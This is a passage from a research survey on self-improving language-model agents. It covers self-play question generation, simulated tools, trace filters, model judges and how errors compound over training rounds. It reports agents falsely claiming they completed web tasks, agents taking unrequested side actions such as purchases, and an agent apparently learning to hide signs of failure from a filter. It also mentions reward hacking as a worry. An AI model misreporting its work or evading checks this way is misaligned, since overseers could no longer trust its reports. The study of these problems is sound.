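After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on a set of mathematics benchmarks. With an untrained proposer it reached 45.0, so training the proposer accounts for much of the gain. But voting selects the most common answer, which is more often wrong on harder problems. VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of the voted answers, measured against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The solver's own scores eventually fell too. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three.

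*Agent0* extended the two-copy design to tool use. But *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that a reward based on the solver's uncertainty has another weakness for agents, because it measures how confused the solver is but not whether the task calls for a tool.

Lu and colleagues reversed the procedure and started from the answers. They sampled 50,000 answers from public training sets, without the original questions. The proposer receives one answer, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as solver and tries to answer the question five times. The proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail.

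On its own, this reward would be highest for questions that nobody could answer. Each question must therefore pass an open-book test, in which a model receives the documents the proposer found and must give the original answer without searching. Lu and colleagues mix in four unrelated documents. Without them, a proposer that had read five biographies could pass the test by asking who was born first, which is easy to answer from those five documents but hopeless for a solver searching all of Wikipedia. During training, the share of questions that passed the test rose from almost none to about half.

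The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores are percentages averaged over seven question-answering test sets, three with questions that mostly need one fact and four with multi-hop questions.

| Training | One-fact sets | Multi-hop sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| Solver only | 53.3 | 37.4 | 44.2 |
| Proposer only | 57.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
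| Both, no open-book test | 49.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| Both, with the test | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |

Without the open-book test, nearly all the benefit of training both roles disappeared. Using seven unrelated documents in the test instead of four lowered the multi-hop score to 35.9. When Lu and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of −0.1 instead of zero for each invalid question, its output became more random and it almost stopped writing valid questions.

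Lu and colleagues describe the method as free of supervision, but the 50,000 answers came from existing labelled datasets. Part of the filter's knowledge also came from outside, because the model used for the open-book test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was larger than most of the models being trained. Still, the method raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1, an agent already trained on labelled questions, from 53.9 to 55.7.

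### Dr. Zero: a search engine and nothing else

Dr. Zero, which Yue and colleagues released in January 2026 and revised in July, does without the list of answers too. Proposer and solver both start from the same model, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Their only outside source is a search engine that returns three passages from English Wikipedia for each query. One round works as follows:

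1. The program gives the proposer a Wikipedia document and a number of hops from one to four.
2. The proposer picks an entity in the document, then searches for a fact connected to it, then for a fact connected to that one, until the chain is long enough. It writes a question that mentions only the starting point, with the last fact as the reference answer.
3. The solver sees the question but not the document, and makes five attempts with the search engine. A program checks each answer for an exact match.
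4. The results determine the proposer's reward, and the proposer trains for 50 steps.
5. The trained proposer writes a new set of questions, and the solver trains on them for 50 steps with GRPO.

The hop count includes the starting point, so the proposer needs no searches to write a one-hop question and two to write a three-hop question. In one one-hop example, the proposer started from a document on the businessman Robert Holmes à Court and asked which university awarded him an agricultural science degree in 1962. The answer, Massey University, was in the document.

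If $k$ of the solver's $n$ attempts match the reference answer, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}(0 < k < n)\,\frac{n-k}{n-1} + r_f .$$

The fraction is 1 when exactly one attempt succeeds and falls steadily as more succeed. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ sets it to zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. The format reward $r_f$, worth up to 0.5, depends on whether the proposer marks its reasoning properly, makes valid tool calls, and supplies a question and an answer that the program can extract. A well-formed question that no attempt answers correctly therefore still earns 0.5, the same as the fraction gives when three of five attempts succeed.

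A question earns no difficulty reward if none of the solver's answers match the reference answer. This discourages wrong reference answers, since the solver will usually fail to match them. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong and ambiguous answers remain. Among rewarded questions, those with only one match in five attempts earn the most but have the weakest evidence that the reference answer is correct, because the match may come from luck or from a mistake that the two roles share.

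#### Where the reward should peak

Other designers have made the proposer's reward highest at a different pass rate. In *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built SESA on top of Search Self-Play. For a pass rate $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, SESA's proposer receives $4p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half. It receives a penalty if all attempts succeed or all fail. The table applies each rule to five attempts, leaving out format rewards and repetition penalties. For R-Zero, an attempt counts as correct if it agrees with the majority, so at least one attempt is always correct.

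| Correct attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| R-Zero | – | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Search Self-Play | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dr. Zero | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SESA | penalty | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 | penalty |

There is little evidence on which reward shape is best. When Yue and colleagues tried a reward that peaks at one half, the 3-billion-parameter solver averaged 0.295 after one round, compared with 0.304 under their own rule. SESA scores 1.2 to 3.2 points above Search Self-Play, but it also keeps a written store of lessons from the solver's failures, so the reward may not explain the gain.

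#### Grouping questions by hops

Training a proposer takes a great deal of computation, because every reward requires several complete attempts by the solver. With standard GRPO, the proposer writes $m$ questions from the same document so that their rewards can serve as a comparison. If the solver attempts each one $n$ times, that makes

$$m + mn = m(n+1)$$

traces per document, or 20 when $m$ and $n$ are both 4.

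Yue and colleagues have the proposer write just one question per document. They compare its reward with those of other questions in the batch that have the same number of hops. For question $i$ with $h$ hops, the advantage is

$$A_{i,h} = \frac{r_i - \mu_h}{\sigma_h + \delta},$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for $h$-hop questions, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With five attempts by the solver, each document now needs six traces.

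Comparing every question with one overall average would take just as little compute, but it made training unstable. If one-hop questions earn 0.3 on average and four-hop questions earn 0.7, a one-hop question that earns 0.5 is a good example of its kind, even though it scores below the four-hop average. Grouping questions by number of hops lets the proposer learn from it.

On eight H100 processors, a round of proposer training took 4.2 hours with this method and 10.6 hours with standard GRPO. The resulting 3-billion-parameter solvers averaged 0.326 and 0.320, respectively. However, standard GRPO did better on three of the four multi-hop test sets, so the faster method may produce solvers that do worse on harder questions.

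#### Results by round

Yue and colleagues compared Dr. Zero with Search-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human questions and answers. Both used the same search engine and the same seven test sets as Search Self-Play. The scores below are the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, so they are not comparable with those of Lu and colleagues, who had a language model accept answers in different words. The last column gives the paper's averages, and the other two were calculated from its scores on each test set.

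| Model | One-hop sets | Multi-hop sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 3B | 0.408 | 0.266 | 0.327 |
| Dr. Zero 3B, round 1 | 0.433 | 0.207 | 0.304 |
| Dr. Zero 3B, round 2 | 0.457 | 0.216 | 0.319 |
| Dr. Zero 3B, round 3 | 0.467 | 0.220 | 0.326 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 0.469 | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| Dr. Zero 7B, round 1 | 0.461 | 0.294 | 0.366 |
| Dr. Zero 7B, round 2 | 0.477 | 0.293 | 0.372 |
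| Dr. Zero 7B, round 3 | 0.479 | 0.275 | 0.360 |

At 3 billion parameters, the two agents' overall scores are nearly equal, at 0.326 and 0.327. Dr. Zero does clearly better than Search-R1 on one-hop questions but clearly worse on multi-hop questions, which are the reason for building an agent that searches repeatedly. The widest gap is on Bamboogle, where Dr. Zero scores 0.200 and Search-R1 scores 0.315.

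The larger model's main reported score, 0.372, comes from its second round. In the third round its score fell to 0.360, with the entire drop on multi-hop questions. Choosing the best round by its test scores slightly overstates the method's performance. A change of 0.012 in a single training run could be chance, but extra rounds brought little or no improvement at either model size. Yue and colleagues also repeated the evaluation to measure its variability. The mean scores from those repeats average 0.323 for the smaller model and 0.369 for the larger.

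A model trained without human questions or answers came close to one that had them, and did much better than earlier methods of the same kind. Yue and colleagues gave R-Zero and a related method, Self-Questioning Language Models, the same search tool. Their 3-billion-parameter solvers averaged 0.256 and 0.233, respectively. In samples of 500 questions from each method, more than 93% were one-hop.

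People set the mix of questions for Dr. Zero's proposer in advance, with one-, two-, three- and four-hop questions in the ratio 4:3:2:1, so the proposer did not discover multi-hop questions by itself. The starting document mattered more than the format reward. Removing the document lowered the smaller model's average after one round from 0.304 to 0.245, while removing the format reward lowered it only to 0.289.

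#### What its designers worry about

Yue and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Performance levels off after two or three rounds. They fear that larger models may undergo entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs become so predictable that it stops trying anything new. They also warn that a loop with no human supervision could lead to reward hacking and amplify bias. Training sometimes failed outright, most often because long exchanges were split into tokens inconsistently between turns, and this affected the 7-billion-parameter model more. With more hops, both roles sometimes broke the required format or ran out of space.

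*SearchMaster* (2026) argues that the pass rate is a limited guide to good search questions because it does not show whether a question needed more than a shallow lookup.

Dr. Zero also depends on short answers that a program can compare. A research report has no single correct version, so scoring one requires another standard. *QUEST* (2026) generates its research tasks along with trees of marking criteria. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose the criteria from a pool supplied by a fixed program. The same model then writes several reports and scores them. The model gets a higher reward for its choice of criteria when the reports reach similar conclusions. This rewards consistency but doesn't check whether the conclusions are true.

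### Simulated users and simulated tools

A search engine returns documents that exist independently of the model. Many other tools are harder to practise with because calling them costs money or changes something, such as a customer's booking. InfTool, described in *Close the Loop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), therefore simulates both the tools and their users.

The process starts with 17,713 descriptions of real programming interfaces. A language model merges duplicates and clarifies vague entries, leaving 3,059 tools. To make a task, a model invents a user and decides what that user knows and still needs to find out. In one case, the user is a logistics coordinator who knows the weight and origin of a frozen shipment and wants to know the freight cost. A simulated user then talks to an assistant, which calls a freight-quote tool, and a simulated server makes up the quote. Other models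 check the conversation and vote on whether to correct it.

The assistant first learns by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on the format of its output and on whether its tool calls match the expected ones. It also earns a score for the quality of its reasoning, but only if the calls are good enough. After each round, the system generates new tasks similar to those on which the assistant was unreliable.

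Li and colleagues tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. They emphasise that a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 19.8% to 70.9%. The lower score is for the base model, which had no instruction training. The ordinary Instruct version scores 62.2%, so 8.7 points is a fairer measure of the gain. The model reached 65.3% after the imitation stage alone, and the later rounds added 5.6 points. A 7-billion-parameter version reached 61.7%.

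On a separate benchmark of customer service tasks, the gains over the Instruct model were larger. Success rose from 40% to 67% on retail tasks, from 26% to 60% on airline tasks and from 21% to 67.5% on telecoms tasks. Some comparisons with other companies' models look unreliable, though. OpenAI's o3 scores zero in all four categories that require parallel calls, which suggests a format mismatch.

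No people labelled InfTool's data, but the method is partly distillation because the model being trained didn't produce the data alone. Qwen3-Coder-30B-Instruct refined the tools and generated data, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for the imitation stage.

The simulations also produced many errors. The checking step found 5,351 hallucinations in single-turn data and repaired 88% of them. In longer conversations it found 3,399 and repaired only 12%, so many samples had to be discarded. Training without this step especially hurt the model's ability to recognise when no available tool fits a request. Its score on this skill fell from 88.9% to 4.9%, so it called tools almost regardless of the request. Li and colleagues add that their simulated users are more rational than real people, who are vague and change their minds.

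The same approach works at a much larger scale. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks with checkable results. Training on traces from these tasks improved Qwen3 models on several benchmarks, including some with real tools. *DIVE* (2026) avoids invented tool results by reversing the usual order. An agent first calls real tools, and their output then serves as the evidence for a task. The task patterns come from 3,000 examples in existing benchmarks.

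### What developers disclose

Generated tasks are part of how companies train their main models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes three kinds of agent training that use them to different degrees:

- For search, several agents built on DeepSeek-V3.2 itself write the training data, starting from obscure people, places and things sampled from web pages.
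- For programming, the tasks come from millions of GitHub records that pair a reported problem with the change that addressed it. An agent only builds the environment in which the code can run.
- For general tool use, an agent created 1,827 environments, along with the tools, the tasks and their solutions.

The general tasks have a safeguard similar to the one in Absolute Zero. Each solution is a program that may call the tools and carry out logical steps but may not read the underlying database. If the program works, the task can be solved with the tools the agent will have. The task may still not resemble anything a user would ask for, and the report states that none of the prompts came from actual user interactions.

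*Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, describes one way to keep generated tasks closer to real ones. The process starts with expert-reviewed work scenarios from the semiconductor industry. A system turns each scenario into an environment with suitable software, then generates tasks that take several steps to complete. Experts review only the scenarios, which are far fewer than the tasks. The developers have since used the same process for game development.

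## How do wrong traces get past the filter?

A filter has to select the attempts an agent trains on, whether people or a model wrote the tasks. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (Patel et al., May 2024) used a filter that kept more failures than successes, yet training on the attempts it kept still helped. A prompted Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat agent attempted the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. It completed 58 (7.14%).

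The filter had no access to the correct answers. It discarded a trace if the model had called the task impossible or written that it could not make progress. It also discarded traces with an empty answer, an answer starting with "No" or "N/A", a website error or unreadable output. There were 58 successes before filtering. The filter happened to keep 58 traces as well, but only 25 of them were successes, so its precision was 43%.

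Accuracy overstates how well the filter works, because nearly all the attempts had failed. The filter's decisions were right 91.9% of the time, but a filter that discarded every trace would have been right 92.9% of the time.

Patel and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on the kept traces, on invented examples, and on both together. For each invented example, the model made up a task on another website, then the page the agent would see and the action it should take, without getting a response from any real website.

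| Training data | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompts only | 7.14% | 58 |
| Kept traces | 8.87% | 72 |
| Kept traces and invented examples | 9.36% | 76 |
| Invented examples only | 6.16% | 50 |
| Kept traces, second round | 8.37% | 68 |

An agent can improve by imitating data that is mostly wrong if that data is, on average, better than its own attempts. The kept traces succeeded 43% of the time, six times the agent's own rate, and even the failed ones were readable and did not end with the agent giving up. Invented examples lacked these advantages. The agent trained on them alone did worse than the untrained agent and produced about 3.9 times as many invalid actions as the agent trained on kept traces.

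The gains are small, though. The best agent completed 18 more tasks than the original. This result comes from one training run, and the agent was tested on the same tasks that produced its training traces.

### Precision depends on the agent as well as the filter

Suppose an agent makes $N$ attempts and a share $p$ of them succeed. The filter keeps a share $r$ of the correct traces and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. That leaves $Npr$ correct traces and $N(1-p)f$ wrong ones, so

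$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

In the WebArena experiment, the filter kept 25 of 58 correct traces ($r$ = 43%) and 33 of 754 wrong ones ($f$ = 4.4%). It kept more wrong traces than correct ones, even though it rejected over 95% of the wrong ones, because they outnumbered the correct ones 13 to 1. To reach 90% precision with the same 25 correct traces, it could have kept at most two wrong ones.

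The table applies the formula to agents with different success rates, holding $r$ at 43%.

| Agent's success rate | Precision if the filter keeps 4.4% of failures | Precision if it keeps 13% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 43% | 20% |
| 20% | 71% | 45% |
| 50% | 91% | 77% |
| 80% | 98% | 93% |

Most of the traces this filter keeps from a weak agent are failures, but the same filter would give fairly clean data from an agent that succeeds half the time. This is another reason to train on tasks of middling difficulty, as many systems that write their own tasks try to do. Overall precision can therefore be misleading. If an agent succeeds on 90% of its easy tasks and 10% of an equal number of hard ones, the filter with $f$ = 4.4% again reaches 91% precision overall. On the hard tasks alone, where the agent has most to learn, the filter's precision is about 52%.

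The filter also discarded more than half of the successful traces, probably in part because it rejected every "N/A" answer, even when that was correct. Some WebArena tasks cannot be done, and the correct response is to say so. An agent that answers "N/A" to every task scores 4.68%.

Neither $r$ nor $f$ is a fixed property of a filter, as the second round of the experiment shows. The agent trained on the kept traces attempted the tasks again, and whenever the filter rejected its new trace, the program tried the original agent's trace instead. The filter kept 131 traces, but only 33 were correct, a precision of 25%. The published figures imply that about 77 of the 812 candidate traces were successes, up from 58. The filter still kept 43% of the successes, but the share of failures it kept had tripled to about 13%.

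Reusing old traces explains some of this increase, but it can have brought back at most the 33 failures from the first round, so at least 65 of the 98 wrong traces must have come from the fine-tuned agent. The filter probably missed them because it looked for admissions of failure and malformed output, and the agent had just trained on traces that contained neither. The agent could have learned to leave out these signs of failure without failing much less often.

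### How many traces a person would have to check

A developer can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the kept traces. If a share $q$ of $n$ sampled traces is correct, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

With a sample of 100 traces, half of them correct, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If 90 are correct, it shrinks to about 6. Reducing the margin to 5 points when half are correct takes about 385 traces. Self-Instruct's check of 200 examples, which found 54% fully valid, has a margin of about 7 points by the same formula.

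Reading a hundred traces takes much less work than writing a dataset, and it is enough to distinguish a filter with 43% precision from one with 90%. Each round needs a new sample, because precision on WebArena fell from 43% to 25% after one round of training. The sample should also cover hard tasks separately. Estimating $r$ and $f$ requires a sample of the rejected traces too, because the kept traces don't show how many correct ones the filter discarded.

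Human readers also make mistakes. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled traces from web agents as successful or not. When a second expert labelled one agent's WebArena traces, the two agreed 89.3% of the time. With that much disagreement, a single reader cannot reliably tell 90% precision from 95%.

### How well model judges do

Language models that read the whole trace also accept many failures, though they seem a better filter than searching for words like "impossible". *AgentRewardBench* compares 12 such judges with labels from six experts, using 1,302 traces from four agents on five benchmarks. GPT-4o had the highest precision, 69.8%, when it was given the agent's reasoning and a text description of the final page. It kept 83.1% of the successful traces. For every judge, at least three in ten of the accepted traces were failures.

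The published percentages for the WebArena tasks correspond to the counts below. The benchmark's own rules compare the agent's answer, or the state of the website, with a stored solution.

| Filter | Successes kept, of 119 | Failures kept, of 191 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 106 | 45 | 70.2% |
| WebArena's rules | 64 | 17 | 79.0% |

The judge kept 24% of the failures. If it did the same for an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time, its precision would be about 23%, well below that of the crude filter from 2024. This comparison is rough because the 2025 agents were more capable and their failures were probably harder to spot.

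The rules made the opposite error and rejected nearly half of the successes, often for trivial reasons. For example, one question asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rules accept only the name, so they reject a full sentence that correctly names Acadia National Park. Patel and colleagues used WebArena's rules to count successes, so some of the 33 kept traces they counted as wrong may have been right.

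Stronger models have since replaced those used by all 12 judges, so 70% is not the limit for judges today. The judges often failed by accepting the agent's false claims. In one task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-VL, opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the GPT-4o judge accepted this. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted that too.

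Giving a judge more information did not always help. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% when it saw a screenshot of the final page, but 62.1% when it also saw the text description. The same model was very poor at detecting unnecessary actions with possible side effects, such as buying products the user had not requested, and only about 7% of its warnings were correct. A trace can therefore complete its task, do something harmful on the way, and still pass the filter.

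### When the judge is the same model

An agent's written account can mislead any judge that relies on it. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also have the same factual errors. If the model has learned the wrong author for a book, it may give that name as the agent and then approve it as the judge.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how a model's ability to state a fact relates to its ability to check one. They fine-tuned eight open models on made-up facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. At intervals, they asked each model to state the fact, confirm the correct answer, and reject a false one. The models consistently learned to check a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated material, they retained the ability to check facts better than the ability to state them.

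The exception came when a fact changed and Davidson and colleagues continued training with the new answer in place of the old one. The models gave the new answer when asked to state the fact, but when asked to check answers, they often confirmed both the old and the new one. A judge in this state would often approve both out-of-date and current traces. Giving the judge the retrieved documents should help, as long as they are current and the judge relies on them rather than on memory.

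Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, set out the condition for a model to improve by judging its own work. Let $J(\pi)$ be the share of a model's attempts that are correct, and $J(\pi_{\text{kept}})$ the share after filtering. The difference is the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_{\text{kept}}) - J(\pi).$$

If fine-tuning falls short of the filtered data's success rate by at most $\varepsilon$, the next model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. For repeated attempts at one task with a filter that accepts or rejects, $J(\pi)$ is the success rate $p$ and $J(\pi_{\text{kept}})$ is the precision. Substituting the formula for precision gives

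$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(r-f)}{pr+(1-p)f},$$

which is positive only if $r > f$ and the attempts include both successes and failures. People often summarise this condition by saying that judging must be more reliable than generating. Strictly, the judge only has to accept correct attempts more often than wrong ones. A judge can meet this condition on average and still fail on a particular false belief. When it accepts every answer that rests on that belief, the filter does nothing to remove the error.

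The gap also depends on having several attempts to choose from. Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each question, so their filters could pick the better ones. The WebArena filter had only one trace per task in the first round. Some of the rise from 7% to 43% may therefore come from keeping easier tasks rather than better attempts.

On two sets of maths problems, Song and colleagues found no positive gap for the smallest models with nearly any judging method, even though those models got some answers right. Among larger models, asking for a written justification before the score worked more consistently than asking for only "correct" or "incorrect". The gap shrank to zero within a few rounds. Most models could not improve themselves on factual recall questions. The study tested 2024 models without tools, so it doesn't rule out self-improvement in a search agent.

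The work on made-up facts suggests why factual recall is difficult to improve this way. A model can neither state nor recognise a fact it has barely seen, and can do both with one it has seen often, so self-judging helps only with facts in between. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. However, they mostly tested whether models could reject false answers that someone else had supplied. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to catch, since it already gave them a high enough probability to generate them.

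### Right answers reached by wrong steps

With a reliable reference answer, the filter no longer depends on what the judge believes, but it still checks only the final answer. For example, if an agent asked which river flows through Marie Curie's birthplace wrongly concludes that she was born in Kraków, it will look up that city, find that it lies on the Vistula, and submit that answer. The answer is correct because Warsaw, her actual birthplace, lies on the same river. Training on this trace teaches the model the wrong birthplace and a careless way of finding such facts.

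Lucky guesses, already a problem for STaR, make this worse. Suppose an agent finds the right evidence for a yes-or-no question 20% of the time and guesses otherwise. All of the well-supported attempts pass the check, and so do half of the guesses. Only a third of the traces with correct answers then rest on real evidence:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, tried to filter traces by the quality of their steps as well as their answers. Their system, AutoTraj, trains a model to use a search engine and run code. They generated 20,000 traces for 10,000 questions with known answers, and 8,413 reached the correct answer. They scored these correct traces for length, repetition and confidence, and rated 2,475 of them low quality.

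None of these scores measures whether a step is true. The confidence score drops to zero if the trace contains a word such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck", so the filter favours traces that sound certain. The Kraków trace would score well if the agent kept it short and avoided such words. A trace in which the agent doubted the birthplace and looked it up again could lose points for both its wording and its length. No one has measured how often this happens in AutoTraj's data.

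### Mistakes that stay in the history

Even if a filter detects a bad step and removes its row, the step stays in the history of later rows, as in the third fastest bird example.

Aksitov and colleagues tested whether removing bad rows by hand helped. They read the data from their 500 pilot traces and deleted rows with problems such as an unhelpful query, an empty thought or a summary that left out something important. This reduced the data from 4,518 rows to 3,015. The smallest model scored 44.7% on Bamboogle after training on the cleaned data and 47.2% after training on all of it.

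The researchers suspected that these leftover mistakes lowered the score, but they also noted that with fewer rows, the model had less chance to learn the code-like format of the prompts. Both explanations are reasonable, but the difference may be due to chance. Scores from repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, larger than the 2.5-point gap. Averaging over ten runs reduces that noise but does not show how much the result would change with another training run or other questions. The experiment is decent evidence that cleaning brought no large benefit, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

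A better test would compare this cleaned dataset with two others. One would have the same number of rows removed at random, to isolate the effect of having less data. The other would have every row with a known mistake in its history removed, to isolate the effect of the leftover mistakes.

In the WebArena experiment, the model's input included only the current page and the previous action, so a bad action appeared in the text of just one later example. But the short history did not undo the action's effects, which could last much longer. For example, later pages might still show a wrong item in the shopping cart.

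### Repairing failed traces

Mistakes in the history are not always harmful. If the agent notices and corrects an error in its next step, the trace is useful for teaching a model to correct its mistakes. Several groups have therefore tried to turn failures into examples of how to succeed.

AutoTraj rewrites traces that have a wrong answer or a low quality score. Gong and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, try to repair all 14,062 such traces. The program kept a repaired trace only if its answer matched the known one and its quality score was high enough. The 7,178 accepted repairs more than doubled the training set, from 5,938 traces to 13,116.

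Without reinforcement learning, doubling the data by adding repaired traces raised the average score on four test sets only from 28.77 to 28.84. Scores rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points on three of the sets. On the fourth, a competition with 30 maths problems, the model solved one fewer problem, which cancelled most of the gain.

Each repaired trace was also paired with its original, and these pairs were used to train a reward model that scored trace quality during reinforcement learning. Adding this reward raised the average score from 28.97 to 34.95. But five of those six points came from the same 30 maths problems, where the model solved seven instead of one. The other three sets improved by between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Repair may well be useful, but the evidence for a large effect comes from only six more solved problems.

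### Training on trial and recovery

Another approach is to leave mistakes in the trace and show the agent recovering from them. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaster, a system built around this idea. The agent first tries out the available tools with sample inputs to learn what they do and which arguments they accept. It then attempts the task, revising its approach when a call fails.

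Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on demonstration traces that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written and filtered. The filter kept a trace only if it solved its task and included the intended behaviour, such as testing tools and recovering from errors. They then measured how often the fine-tuned model solved tasks in StableToolBench, which covers many kinds of software tools.

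| Demonstrations used for fine-tuning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.7% |
| No filtering of traces | 56.4% |
| No self-correction | 56.2% |
| No trial phase | 55.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the full method reached 66.4%, compared with 61.5% for an agent whose demonstrations showed only correct tool use, without trials or recovery. On a separate test with unfamiliar tools, the biggest improvement was in avoiding failed calls.

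An agent that has seen only flawless traces hasn't practiced recovering from its own mistakes, so it makes sense that including mistakes in the traces helps. But the demonstrations came from a stronger model, so the results show that recovery is worth teaching, not that a model can teach it to itself. The researchers also acknowledge that trying out tools is risky. A trial search does little harm, but a trial call to a tool that deletes files could do serious damage.

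### Training the critic alongside the agent

The third approach adds a critic that the agent can consult during a task. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) trained one model to act as both a search agent and its own critic. When the agent seems stuck, it can ask for feedback. The model then reads the trace as the critic, writes a suggestion, and resumes the search as the agent.

The first training examples are built from the agent's own failed traces. A teacher model, Kimi-K2.5, finds where each trace first went wrong. The program keeps the trace up to that point and inserts a request for feedback. The teacher then writes the feedback and a new continuation. Only traces that now reach the known answer enter the data, about 17,000 in total.

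Ordinary reinforcement learning would handle these rescued traces badly, because it would reward the wrong turn as much as the recovery. Liu and colleagues therefore shift the credit. For each question, they compare the success rate of attempts that asked for feedback with that of attempts that did not. Call the difference $g$, limited to at most 0.5. If a successful attempt with feedback has a positive advantage $A$ and $g$ is positive, each token receives

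$$\tilde{A}_t = \begin{cases} \max(A - \lambda g,\ 0) & \text{before the request} \\ A & \text{in the request itself} \\ A + \lambda g & \text{after the feedback} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. If feedback raises the success rate from 25% to 75% and $A$ is 0.8, the steps before the request get 0.55 and the steps after the feedback get 1.05. The agent still gets some credit for the steps that led it astray, but less than for those that put it right.

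The critic learns from pairs of traces that began similarly and both asked for feedback, where one succeeded and the other failed. Preference training makes the critic more likely to give the feedback from the successful trace. Training alternates between the agent and the critic, for five rounds in total.

Alternating between training the critic and training the agent worked better than training either alone. On a set of multi-hop questions, scored by the average of two measures of answer accuracy, training only the critic raised the score from 67.7 to 71.3. Training only the agent raised it to a peak of 84.2 before it fell to 83.6, while alternating raised it to 86.6. In the later rounds, each version of the agent also did best with the critic from the same round. A critic trained to correct an earlier agent's errors was less useful once the agent started making different ones, much as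 the WebArena filter became less effective after one round of fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often an answer contained at least one factual claim that the agent's searches did not support. Averaged over seven test sets, the rate was 29.9% for the original model, 17.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, and 12.6% with the full method. Rewarding correct answers therefore accounts for most of the improvement, even though that reward does not depend on the evidence. The trained critic accounts for the remaining five percentage points.

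About one answer in eight still contained an unsupported claim. The system also had help that a fully self-taught agent would lack, including known answers, a teacher to write the first corrections, and GPT-5.1 to screen the pairs of feedback.

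## When do repeated rounds strengthen a mistake?

An agent trained on some wrong traces will repeat some of those mistakes when it generates data for the next round. The filter may remove them this time. Whether a mistake fades or spreads depends on how often the filter keeps it, compared with how often it keeps the correct alternative.

### The odds arithmetic

Suppose an agent has two ways of handling a certain kind of task, one wrong and one right, and uses the wrong one in a share $w_0$ of its attempts. The filter keeps a share $k_w$ of the wrong attempts and $k_r$ of the right ones, and the next model reproduces the kept data exactly. The odds of the wrong habit are its share divided by the share of the right one. Each round multiplies them by the same factor, so after $n$ rounds

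$$\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\left(\frac{k_w}{k_r}\right)^n .$$

If a mistake appears in 10% of a model's attempts, the odds of a wrong attempt start at 1 to 9. If the filter keeps 90% of the wrong attempts and 60% of the right ones, those odds grow by half every round. If it instead keeps 60% of the wrong attempts and 90% of the right ones, the odds shrink by a third every round.

| Round | Wrong habit's share, if the filter favours it | Wrong habit's share, if the filter disfavours it |
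|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 46% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 87% | 0.2% |

Only the ratio of the keep rates matters. A much stricter filter that keeps 9% of the wrong attempts and 6% of the right ones gives the same 46% after five rounds.

A filter can favour a particular mistake even if it rejects most failures, for example when a judge shares the agent's false belief.

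The formula predicts the direction of change better than its speed. Real training moves a model only part of the way towards matching its training data, and training on one task changes behaviour on others. Keep rates also change, as they did in Patel and colleagues' second round on WebArena.

### Sharpening

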